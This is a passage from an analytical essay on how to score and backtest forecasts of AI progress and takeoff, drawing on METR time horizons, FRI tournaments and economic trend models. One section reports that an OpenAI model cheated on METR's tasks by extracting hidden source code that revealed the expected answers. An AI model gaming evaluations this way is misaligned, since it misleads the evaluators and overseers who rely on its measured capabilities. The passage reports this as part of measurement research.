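log score so far = −ln(1 − F(t))

One forecaster might give a 15% chance of arrival by the end of 2025 and another 1%. If nothing arrives by then, the first has a log loss of −ln(0.85), or 0.163, and the second has a log loss of 0.010. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.85, or about 1.16, in favor of the second. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then put 54% on the second. Non-arrival so far is therefore only weak evidence for long timelines over short ones.

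A grader who repeats this each year has to avoid counting the same year twice. If the first forecaster gave a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2026, their probability of no arrival in 2026, given none before, was 0.70/0.85. Another year without arrival then adds a penalty of 0.194, for a total of 0.357, which equals −ln(0.70). Adding 0.357 to the 0.163 from a year earlier would penalize the forecaster twice for 2025.

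The evidence that non-arrival provides against a forecaster is also limited. A rival can't have given non-arrival a probability above 100%, so the likelihood ratio in the rival's favor can't exceed 1/(1 − F(t)), where F(t) is the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by time t. This limit is 2 when the forecaster's median date passes and 10 when the 90th percentile date does.

In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts, Kokotajlo and Halstead both gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, their forecasts will be penalised equally, even though their medians are 14 months apart. If it still hasn't arrived by November 2027, Kokotajlo's median, Lifland will have given that outcome about 1.7 times the probability Kokotajlo did, assuming that Lifland's probability of arrival rises evenly between his published percentiles.

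The arrival of an Automated Coder would be stronger evidence. On the same assumption, Kokotajlo's forecast gives about a 4% chance of arrival in each month of autumn 2027 up to his median, and Lifland's gives 1.3%. Arrival in September 2027 would therefore favour Kokotajlo's forecast by a factor of about three.

Before scoring a date, the grader has to remove the effect of any condition attached to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, the median expert gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Both forecasts assumed that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which had a probability of 80%. Without that assumption, the probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and the median moves to around 2057. These last two figures are approximate because they combine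 medians from separate questions.

### A tournament with three years of results

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has a longer record than the AI Digest survey. In 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They were either experts in one of these fields or superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

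| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average log score | 2.60 | 1.55 |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both also overestimated progress in climate technology, and there the experts were sometimes further off. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Average accuracy over all topics therefore doesn't show who forecasts AI well.

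Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat the trend rule. A good score on questions about AI is therefore little evidence of a forecaster's skill unless it is compared with a simple rule's score on the same questions.

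### A panel forecast that events caught up with

In the same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, FRI asked its panel how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The longest horizon when the survey began was 1.5 hours.

| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median date for an 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
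| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two medians, with more than seven months left. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would pass the 8-hour mark in autumn 2026 and reach about 12 hours by the end of December. The experts' median would then be 1.8 doublings too low.

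Taken together, the experts' two medians also imply an odd path, in which the horizon doubles in about seven months and then takes around three years to double again. Any single expert may not have believed this, since the medians can come from different people, but FRI could have found out by asking each expert to forecast the whole path.

The final score may depend on METR's choice of tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR updated the chart in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to the title of METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. FRI will have to apply a question written for the old tasks to a chart based on new ones. Small misses wouldn't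 mean much in any case, since *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in the human working times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

### Twenty questions and one trend

Benchmark scores tend to rise together because the same new models raise them. The o3 announcement lifted the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% and the SWE-bench score by almost 17 points. A forecaster who had expected such a model would have scored better on both questions because of one correct belief.

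If every pair of n questions has errors with correlation ρ, their average is about as informative as this many independent questions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between questions | Effective number out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

Adding correlated questions soon stops helping, because the effective number of questions can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between questions. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand benchmark questions provide less information than two independent ones.

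Correlation between questions greatly affects the comparison of experts with superforecasters. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the four AI outcomes in FRI's tournament gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, which would be strong evidence if the questions were independent. If one trend drove all four outcomes, the evidence is closer to that from a single question, where the typical ratio is only 2.8 to 1.

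A tournament can reduce this problem by asking for conditional forecasts. The superforecasters gave 9.3% to the MATH result and 7.2% to the MMLU result. Multiplying these gives a probability of less than 1% that both would happen. But a superforecaster who had already seen the MATH result might have raised the MMLU forecast to 60%. The probability of both would then be 5.6%, and the grader would penalise the surprise about AI progress once instead of twice. Without conditional forecasts, a grader can still group related questions, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did for AI 2027.

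Adding forecasters doesn't help with this problem. A survey of 421 people can measure the average opinion precisely, but if they all answer the same five benchmark questions about the same year, their forecasts are all scored against one short period of AI history.

### Whether accurate forecasters are right about takeoff

In FRI's tournament, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Good scores on near-term questions therefore didn't identify the people to trust about takeoff.

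Epoch AI grouped respondents to the AI Digest survey by when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. On the questions about five benchmarks, those who expected this by 2030 averaged −0.014 and those who expected it later averaged 0.059 (higher is better). Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny, and it is not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Even a significant difference would have shown only that one group understood those benchmarks better in 2025.

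In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland reports that three of the organization's own staff did well, with Jonas Vollmer coming 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. He names only staff who agreed to be named, and he kept his own entry anonymous because he was in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method. All three named colleagues did worst on a benchmark where progress was slower than they had expected.

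He also remarks that the respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for human-level AI, which would naively suggest that AI is on track for 2030. But respondents with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning would support their dates too.

The link can fail because people disagree about what benchmark results mean as well as how fast they improve. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. An important difference between them is how much closer each thinks benchmark gains bring AI to replacing human work. Two such people could make identical benchmark forecasts, and so receive identical scores, but still disagree by decades about takeoff.

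Company results show how large this gap in interpretation can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. In May, Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated 80% success rate on METR tasks about three hours long. The models and tasks differ, but a forecaster could predict METR's chart perfectly and still be wrong about how much research AI can do.

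A link could still exist despite the near-zero correlation. Only a few of the tournament's 38 questions were about AI, and noise in the scores makes real relationships harder to detect. If only a fifth of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.18. In the AI Digest survey, 90% of respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, which left few people with very long timelines to compare.

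Forecasters could also choose near-term questions on which believers in a fast takeoff and sceptics expect different answers. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people, some of whom gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 and some 0.12%. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1. The participants instead looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their beliefs most. Argument alone may not change those beliefs. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the earlier tournament did not materially change either side's views.

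Greenblatt did something similar with Anthropic's forecast of AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, to which he gave a probability of about 6%. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he worked backwards to what should happen first if Anthropic was right. AI would make research engineers almost 3 times as fast by June 2026 and 5 times as fast by September, whereas he expected about 1.75 times by the end of the year. He also committed to raising his 6% to perhaps 15% if progress by June looked like the path Anthropic's forecast implied, which would multiply the odds by about 2.8.

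That is much more than the 1.16 from a year of non-arrival, but uplift is much harder to measure than a benchmark score. METR, which found in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, also collected the staff's estimates of their productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. That is too low if METR is right. The staff's estimate would put AI ahead of even the path Greenblatt drew up for Anthropic on engineering speed, but nobody has checked it against their output.

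## Testing trend forecasts on withheld data

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend don't have to wait years to learn how well their method works. They can go back to a past date, hide everything that happened afterwards, and try to forecast it. This is a backtest, and it has five steps:

1. Choose a cut-off date in the past.
2. Fit the trend using only the data that existed by then.
3. Forecast the values after the cut-off.
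4. Compare the forecasts with what happened, and record the errors at each distance ahead.
5. Move the cut-off forward and repeat.

With ten yearly observations and a trend fitted to six years at a time, the first cut-off is year 6, which leaves four years to forecast, 7 to 10. Moving the cut-off forward one year at a time leaves three years, then two, then one, for a total of ten forecasts. A backtest is harder to pass than a test of fit, because a curve with enough adjustable parameters can follow past data closely and still forecast badly.

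### How the future leaks in

Withholding a random fifth of the data, a common way to test models in other fields, is a mistake for a time series because the model is still fitted to observations from after the withheld ones. METR's estimates of the 50% time horizon show how much difference this makes. Suppose an analyst withholds GPT-5, released in August 2025, but keeps o3 from April (121 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 from November (320 minutes). A straight line between them on a logarithmic scale gives about 200 minutes for GPT-5, close to METR's estimate of 214. But a forecaster in February 2025 had only the older models. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes at the doubling time METR had then found, about seven months, gives 104 minutes for GPT-5.

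Near-duplicate tasks leak information in the same way. METR's test suite groups its tasks into about 80 families, and tasks within a family can be very similar. So when METR (2026) compared ways of modelling how success falls with task length, it withheld a whole family at a time. This tests predictions for unfamiliar tasks, but not for future AI systems.

Later revisions are harder to spot. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger test suite, on which the horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 56 to 60. This shortened the horizon's doubling time between those two models from 211 days to 174. An analyst who sets the cut-off at February 2025 but downloads the current figures gets the faster trend, which nobody could have calculated at the time. Extending that trend by a year gives a forecast of about four hours instead of three.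 To avoid this, the analyst needs the data as they stood at each cut-off. METR keeps both sets of estimates online, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has a dated log of additions and corrections.

### The costs of 53 technologies

The record of AI progress is too short to show how reliable trend forecasts usually are. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, got around this problem by collecting yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, milk and many chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

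Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The shocks are permanent. If solar panels become unusually cheap one year, the model expects further declines from the new price, whereas a fitted trend line would expect the price to return to the line. To forecast, Farmer and Lafond took the average yearly change over the last m years and extended it from the latest cost. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock and τ is the number of years ahead, then

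expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in estimating the drift, which has a larger effect at longer forecast distances and a smaller one when the record is longer. The table gives the typical error in multiples of K, without the small-sample correction needed when K is an estimate.

| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes | 16 yearly changes | Drift known exactly |
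|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

Forecasting from a short record of past data adds little error one year ahead, but more than doubles the error 20 years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond then made all 6,391 forecasts their data allowed with m set at 5, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A likely reason is that shocks are correlated from one year to the next, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. They added a correlation parameter to the model and chose its value, 0.63, to make the predicted errors match the real ones, which they then did at nearly every distance. Estimates of the parameter from the individual cost records averaged only about 0.25, which was too low to explain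 the errors. The backtest therefore supports the formula's prediction of how errors grow with distance more strongly than its prediction of how large they are.

The 6,391 forecasts are also far from independent, because they overlap in time and long records supply most of them. The formula for counting forecasts implies that the 79-year record of American milk prices alone supplies about a fifth. Farmer and Lafond dealt with the overlap by simulating thousands of artificial cost histories, running the whole backtest on each, and checking whether the real errors fell within the simulated range. Giving each technology equal weight didn't change the results much.

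The test still uses some information from after the cut-offs, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether its cost was falling. The 13 technologies they dropped include nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would fail to last. Farmer and Lafond showed that randomly removing half of the remaining technologies made little difference, but this doesn't test the effect of the original selection.

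Adding a cause to the trend doesn't necessarily improve the forecast. Under Wright's law, costs fall as the total quantity produced grows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on this law with forecasts based on time alone, and finds that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that either is right, and the same is true of agreement among the AI Futures Project's three methods for dating the Automated Coder.

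### An explosion in world output

Many takeoff models predict acceleration, so steady exponential trends test them only mildly. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, tested an accelerating model on the whole world economy. His data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. In his model the growth rate tends to rise with output, and random shocks also affect it. Like the superexponential curves for time horizons, modeled output can reach infinity on a finite date. Fitted to all the data, the model puts the median date for that at 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

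To see whether the industrial revolution broke with the earlier pattern, Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there to 1820. He then calculated the percentile of actual 1820 output among the simulated values, and repeated this for other dates. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, in no particular order.

| Period | Real output compared with the simulations |
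|---|---|
| 1820 | 95th percentile |
| 1870 and 1913 | above the 90th percentile |
| Since 1990 | four low values in a row |

Even when fitted to data up to 1820, the model underestimated growth to 1870, and then to 1913. The probability that three given results in a row would all exceed the 90th percentile of the model's predictions is one in a thousand. The probability of such a run occurring anywhere in the sequence is still only about 1%. Roodman concluded that growth in the 19th century broke with the past. Since 1990, growth has instead been slower and steadier than the model predicted from earlier history.

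The test was generous to the model, because Roodman already knew about the industrial revolution when he chose an accelerating equation, and his figures for early output are modern reconstructions. The model still erred in both directions, so its explosion date deserves much less confidence than its range of 2031 to 2063 suggests. The model also gives a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that growth never explodes, but that figure assumes the equation is correct, and the backtest is evidence that it isn't.

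Accelerating growth can slow down, as it did after an earlier forecast. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, said it would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) offers an explanation for both the long acceleration in growth and its end. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback ended once richer families began having fewer children, and in the leading economies output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. If AI can do the work of researchers, more output could again lead to more ideas by supporting more AI researchers. That is a reason to take explosive growth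 seriously, but it rests on a theory about AI that the old trend can't establish, because AI researchers would be a new part of the mechanism.

### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

METR's trend has had at least one real test. In March 2025 a METR team including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) reported that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. With the published doubling time of 207 days, the forecast for 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, is

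60 minutes × 2^(346/207) ≈ 190 minutes

METR put that model's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 3.8, or nearly two doublings.

METR had changed both the test suite and the analysis by then, so the comparison is not exact. The 60 minutes is also a later figure, and the original paper's 50 minutes would have given a forecast of about 160 minutes. But these changes are too small to account for the forecast's error. Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few public tasks, and counting only the private ones gives 7 hours 11 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and even 5 hours is well above the forecast of 190 minutes.

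The miss looks less exceptional when compared with forecasts for other technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. If their fitted relationship holds for time horizons, K is about 0.95 on a natural logarithmic scale, and a forecast from six years of data would typically be off by a factor of 2.7 after 346 days. It would be too low by a factor of 3.8 or more about one time in eleven. The comparison is rough because the time horizon isn't a cost and was growing faster than any of the 53 technologies improved. The time horizon's record up to 2025 was also fairly smooth, so a forecaster relying on it alone would have expected a smaller error.

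The forecast also depends on the starting date of the fit. METR published doubling times for three starting dates. The last two columns of the table below use the doubling times from the newer suite. The first extrapolates from 60 minutes in February 2025, and the second extends Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Start of fit | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, newer suite | Forecast for 5 February 2026 | Horizon reaches a working year |
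|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.4 hours | January 2030 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.3 hours | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 15 hours | November 2027 |

The measured 12 hours falls between the last two forecasts, but this is weak evidence for the later starting dates. METR fitted these doubling times in January 2026, using models released through most of the forecast year, so the fits already included much of the data the forecasts are meant to predict.

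A fair test of the January figures has to start from the longest horizon on the newer suite in January, which was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Projecting that forward by the 73 days between the two releases gives 6.9, 7.9 or 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6, depending on the doubling time. All three are below the 12-hour estimate but inside its interval of 5 to 66 hours, so this test can't show which starting date is best. The trends' forecasts differ enough to tell apart only over longer periods, and by then METR may have changed the tasks again.

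Farmer and Lafond found that their errors fell as they used more years of data. The pattern was similar with up to 35 years of data, although only five technologies had records that long. This favours using a long record if the process stays the same. If AI development sped up in 2024, the older data describe a process that has ended, and a later starting date is better. But a forecaster who picks 2024 after seeing the chart may be mistaking a run of good luck for a new trend. Forecasters can guard against this by fixing a rule for choosing the starting date in advance, such as always using the last three years, and backtesting the rule.

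Errors in the task lengths matter less for the growth rate. ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the growth rate doesn't change. But an error that varies with task length can change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. Fithian's finding that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute ones raises a similar concern. Leading models were crossing that range in 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the task-length scale.

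### What a successful backtest shows

If a trend passes a backtest, the process behind it was stable enough to forecast over the periods tested and as far ahead as the test looked. The backtest's errors also show how wide the range around the next forecast should be. Accuracy one year ahead is weak evidence of accuracy five years ahead, and METR's data go back only to 2019, so they contain few separate five-year periods to test.

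A trend can also pass tests on withheld data for years while the process is approaching a limit. If the time horizon follows an S-shaped curve, an exponential fitted to its early part is only 11% too high when the horizon reaches a tenth of its ceiling, which is far less than METR's measurement error. At half the ceiling, the exponential is twice the true value. METR says it doesn't fit S-shaped curves partly because tiny differences in the early data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

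Feedback from AI to AI research can go undetected in the same way. Suppose AI adds 1% to the speed of progress at first, and the addition doubles every year. After four years, AI has contributed about two and a half months of extra progress. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that raises it by less than 30%, so a model with no feedback could easily pass a backtest over those years. After ten years, the extra progress comes to almost 15 years, so models with and without feedback forecast very different takeoffs even though their predictions for the withheld data are nearly the same.

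No choice of cut-off solves this problem, because no period in the data contains AI that does all the research. The closest case is Anthropic's recent record. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) describes METR's plot of test scores for all of the company's models, including three unreleased ones. The line becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research. If the horizon had been doubling every four months and the pace then doubled, a forecast from the earlier data would be three doublings too low after a year, even if the trend had done well in earlier backtests. Outsiders can't check this without the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

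Other evidence points to slower progress outside the tests. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found continued exponential growth on tasks that a computer can check but weaker results on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's internal research tasks and finds that the real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Records like OpenAI's would be better for backtesting forecasts of research automation, but they cover only a few months so far.

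## Why a takeoff model is hard to validate

No AI has yet gone from matching human researchers to far surpassing them, so we can't yet test a takeoff model's main prediction against an outcome. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes this prediction, which is that automated research could compress many years of progress into months. Backtests and scored forecasts cover only the years before a takeoff.

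### Substitutes for a completed takeoff

The agricultural and industrial revolutions are the usual historical comparisons, because economic growth became much faster after each. But there are only two, and historians single them out because growth sped up, so they can't show how often a promising technology fails to speed up growth. Both also took generations, with people doing all the inventing, whereas a company can copy an AI that does research as soon as it has the chips to run the copy.

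The first transition wasn't a good guide to the second. Roodman's accelerating model, fitted to world output up to 1820, underestimated the growth that followed. A model fitted to both transitions could be just as wrong about a third transition.

AI has already passed the best humans in some single domains, such as board games, and a modeller can find both fast and slow precedents among them. Chess programs took about 30 years to get from amateur tournaments in the 1960s to beating the world champion in 1997. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and after three days it was better than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The 30 years include the human research behind the programs, while the three days cover only the final training run.

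Games also lack the feedback loop of a takeoff, because a better Go program doesn't help anyone design its successor. The result of a Go game is clear as soon as it ends, whereas researchers may need months to find out whether an idea was good. The AI Futures Project uses AI's past progress through the range of human ability to estimate how fast research taste will improve. This is a reasonable way to set an input, but it doesn't test the feedback loop.

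The closest real case is Anthropic's recent speed-up. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Both could be right, since companies spend money on experiments and staff as well as training compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not settle the cause.

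Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this evidence supports an early date for automated research more strongly than it supports a fast takeoff afterwards. He divides the feedback loop behind a fast takeoff, with the stock of compute held fixed, into three links:

- **More capable AI provides more research labour.** This link now looks much stronger to him, because a moderate gain in capability produced a large gain in labour.
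- **More labour produces more research effort.** A doubling of speed rules out the most severe compute bottlenecks, but a bottleneck could still appear later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, which a fixed stock of compute wouldn't allow.
- **More effort produces more capable AI.** Some recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, so he considers this link somewhat stronger too.

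Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should change their view of the third link more, since something must have made progress faster. Anthropic's compute grew throughout, so its record doesn't test the loop under the condition Davidson cares about.

### Rival models that agree on the past

Two models can fit the same history and still predict very different takeoffs. If the time horizon's first doubling takes time d, the first four doublings take 4d on an exponential curve. They take 3.44d, or 14% less, on an accelerating curve like AI 2027's, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

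METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. The interval extends from 18% below the estimate to 23% above it, so a 14% difference from the estimate falls within it.

The horizons of individual models are even less certain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729, so the true value could be 2.3 times the estimate. By the end of the accelerating curve's fourth doubling, its horizon is only about 1.5 times the exponential curve's, and the curves would need nearly six doublings to differ by a factor of 2.3. Six doublings from Opus 4.5 would give a horizon of about 340 hours, but METR calls measurements above 16 hours, only 1.6 doublings from Opus 4.5, unreliable on the suite it was using.

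The intervals somewhat overstate the problem because all the models attempt the same tasks. An unusual set of tasks can push all their horizons in the same direction, and part of that error cancels when an analyst compares the horizons.

But the analyst also has to estimate d from the same data, which makes the curves harder to tell apart. An exponential curve with a doubling time of 0.86d completes four doublings at the same time as the accelerating curve, and until then the two horizons never differ by more than about 16%. The next table shows what happens afterwards if d is 4.5 months. In the AI 2027 model, the superhuman coder was about 16 doublings away, so twelve remain after the first four.

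| Period | Exponential curve | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 doublings | 15 months | 15 months |
| Next 12 doublings | 46 months | 21 months |

A difference too small to measure in the first 15 months becomes two years in the forecast.

A longer record can rule out some accelerating curves. METR compared curves fitted to data on models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. The 10% rule, under which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, can also be tested against past data, because it implies that doublings took nearly three times as long ten doublings ago. But forecasters who expect acceleration to begin only at horizons of weeks or months can accept this evidence, because the old data contain no such horizons.

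Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can call AI progress exponential without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. No measure of AI capability has this property. In Fithian's analysis of the time horizon, for example, a tenfold increase is much easier at some task lengths than at others. A forecast of when an AI will first do a specified job can still be right or wrong, because the date doesn't depend on such a scale.

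The equations for research effort are also hard to validate, because different assumptions can produce the same figure. The AI Futures Project calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. The formula that Whitfill and Wu use can produce this factor whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes, if the two have equal weight and the speed of progress is proportional to research effort.

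| Elasticity of substitution | Labour increase that gives a 1.7-fold speed-up | Speed-up with 12 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 5.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 2.6 times | 5 times |

The speed-up is almost over in the first row and has hardly begun in the second. An analyst who knew only the 1.7 figure couldn't tell which row was right. Knowing how much AI had increased research labour would help, but estimates from uplift studies vary widely.

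### How METR's measurements have moved

METR estimates a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, by fitting a curve to its success rates on tasks of different lengths. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. It changed earlier models' horizons less, so it also slowed the measured growth. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which is more than half of the gap between the exponential and accelerating growth curves after four doublings.

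The curve can still give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made its curve shallower. When METR changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The task suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those, and the other 26 times are estimates. The Decoder reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. A few successes or failures can therefore substantially change a leading model's measured time horizon.

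The estimated times are also noisy. METR found that about 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than they appear, because overestimates are more likely to end up at the top of the list. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler found that METR also underestimates horizons by averaging only the successful human attempts. Accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

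Cheating had an even larger effect on the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimate depends on how it counts those attempts:

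| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. Discarding the attempts left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, so it was not a neutral choice.

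METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, partly from other test scores and partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a sensible way to judge the risk from one model. But a forecaster can't use that conclusion to test the trend, because METR reached it partly by assuming that the trend had continued.

METR's November 2026 update addresses the shortage of long tasks but creates a new problem, because open-ended work often needs human judges. In one task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change to more creative evaluations and said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

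A new task suite also makes it harder to extend an old trend. When METR changed suites in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Forecasters need several models measured on both suites so that they don't mistake a change of tasks for a change in the pace of AI progress.

Evidence from real work makes it unclear which outcome a model should predict. Naam puts the 80% horizon on internal work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two had the highest scores on its capabilities index.

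Growth can be fast even when horizons are short. OpenAI reports that success on its four-to-eight-hour research tasks rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. In a separate breakdown by type of work, success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A forecast of "research automation" could look correct or badly wrong depending on which of these tasks a grader chooses.

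### What the uplift studies found

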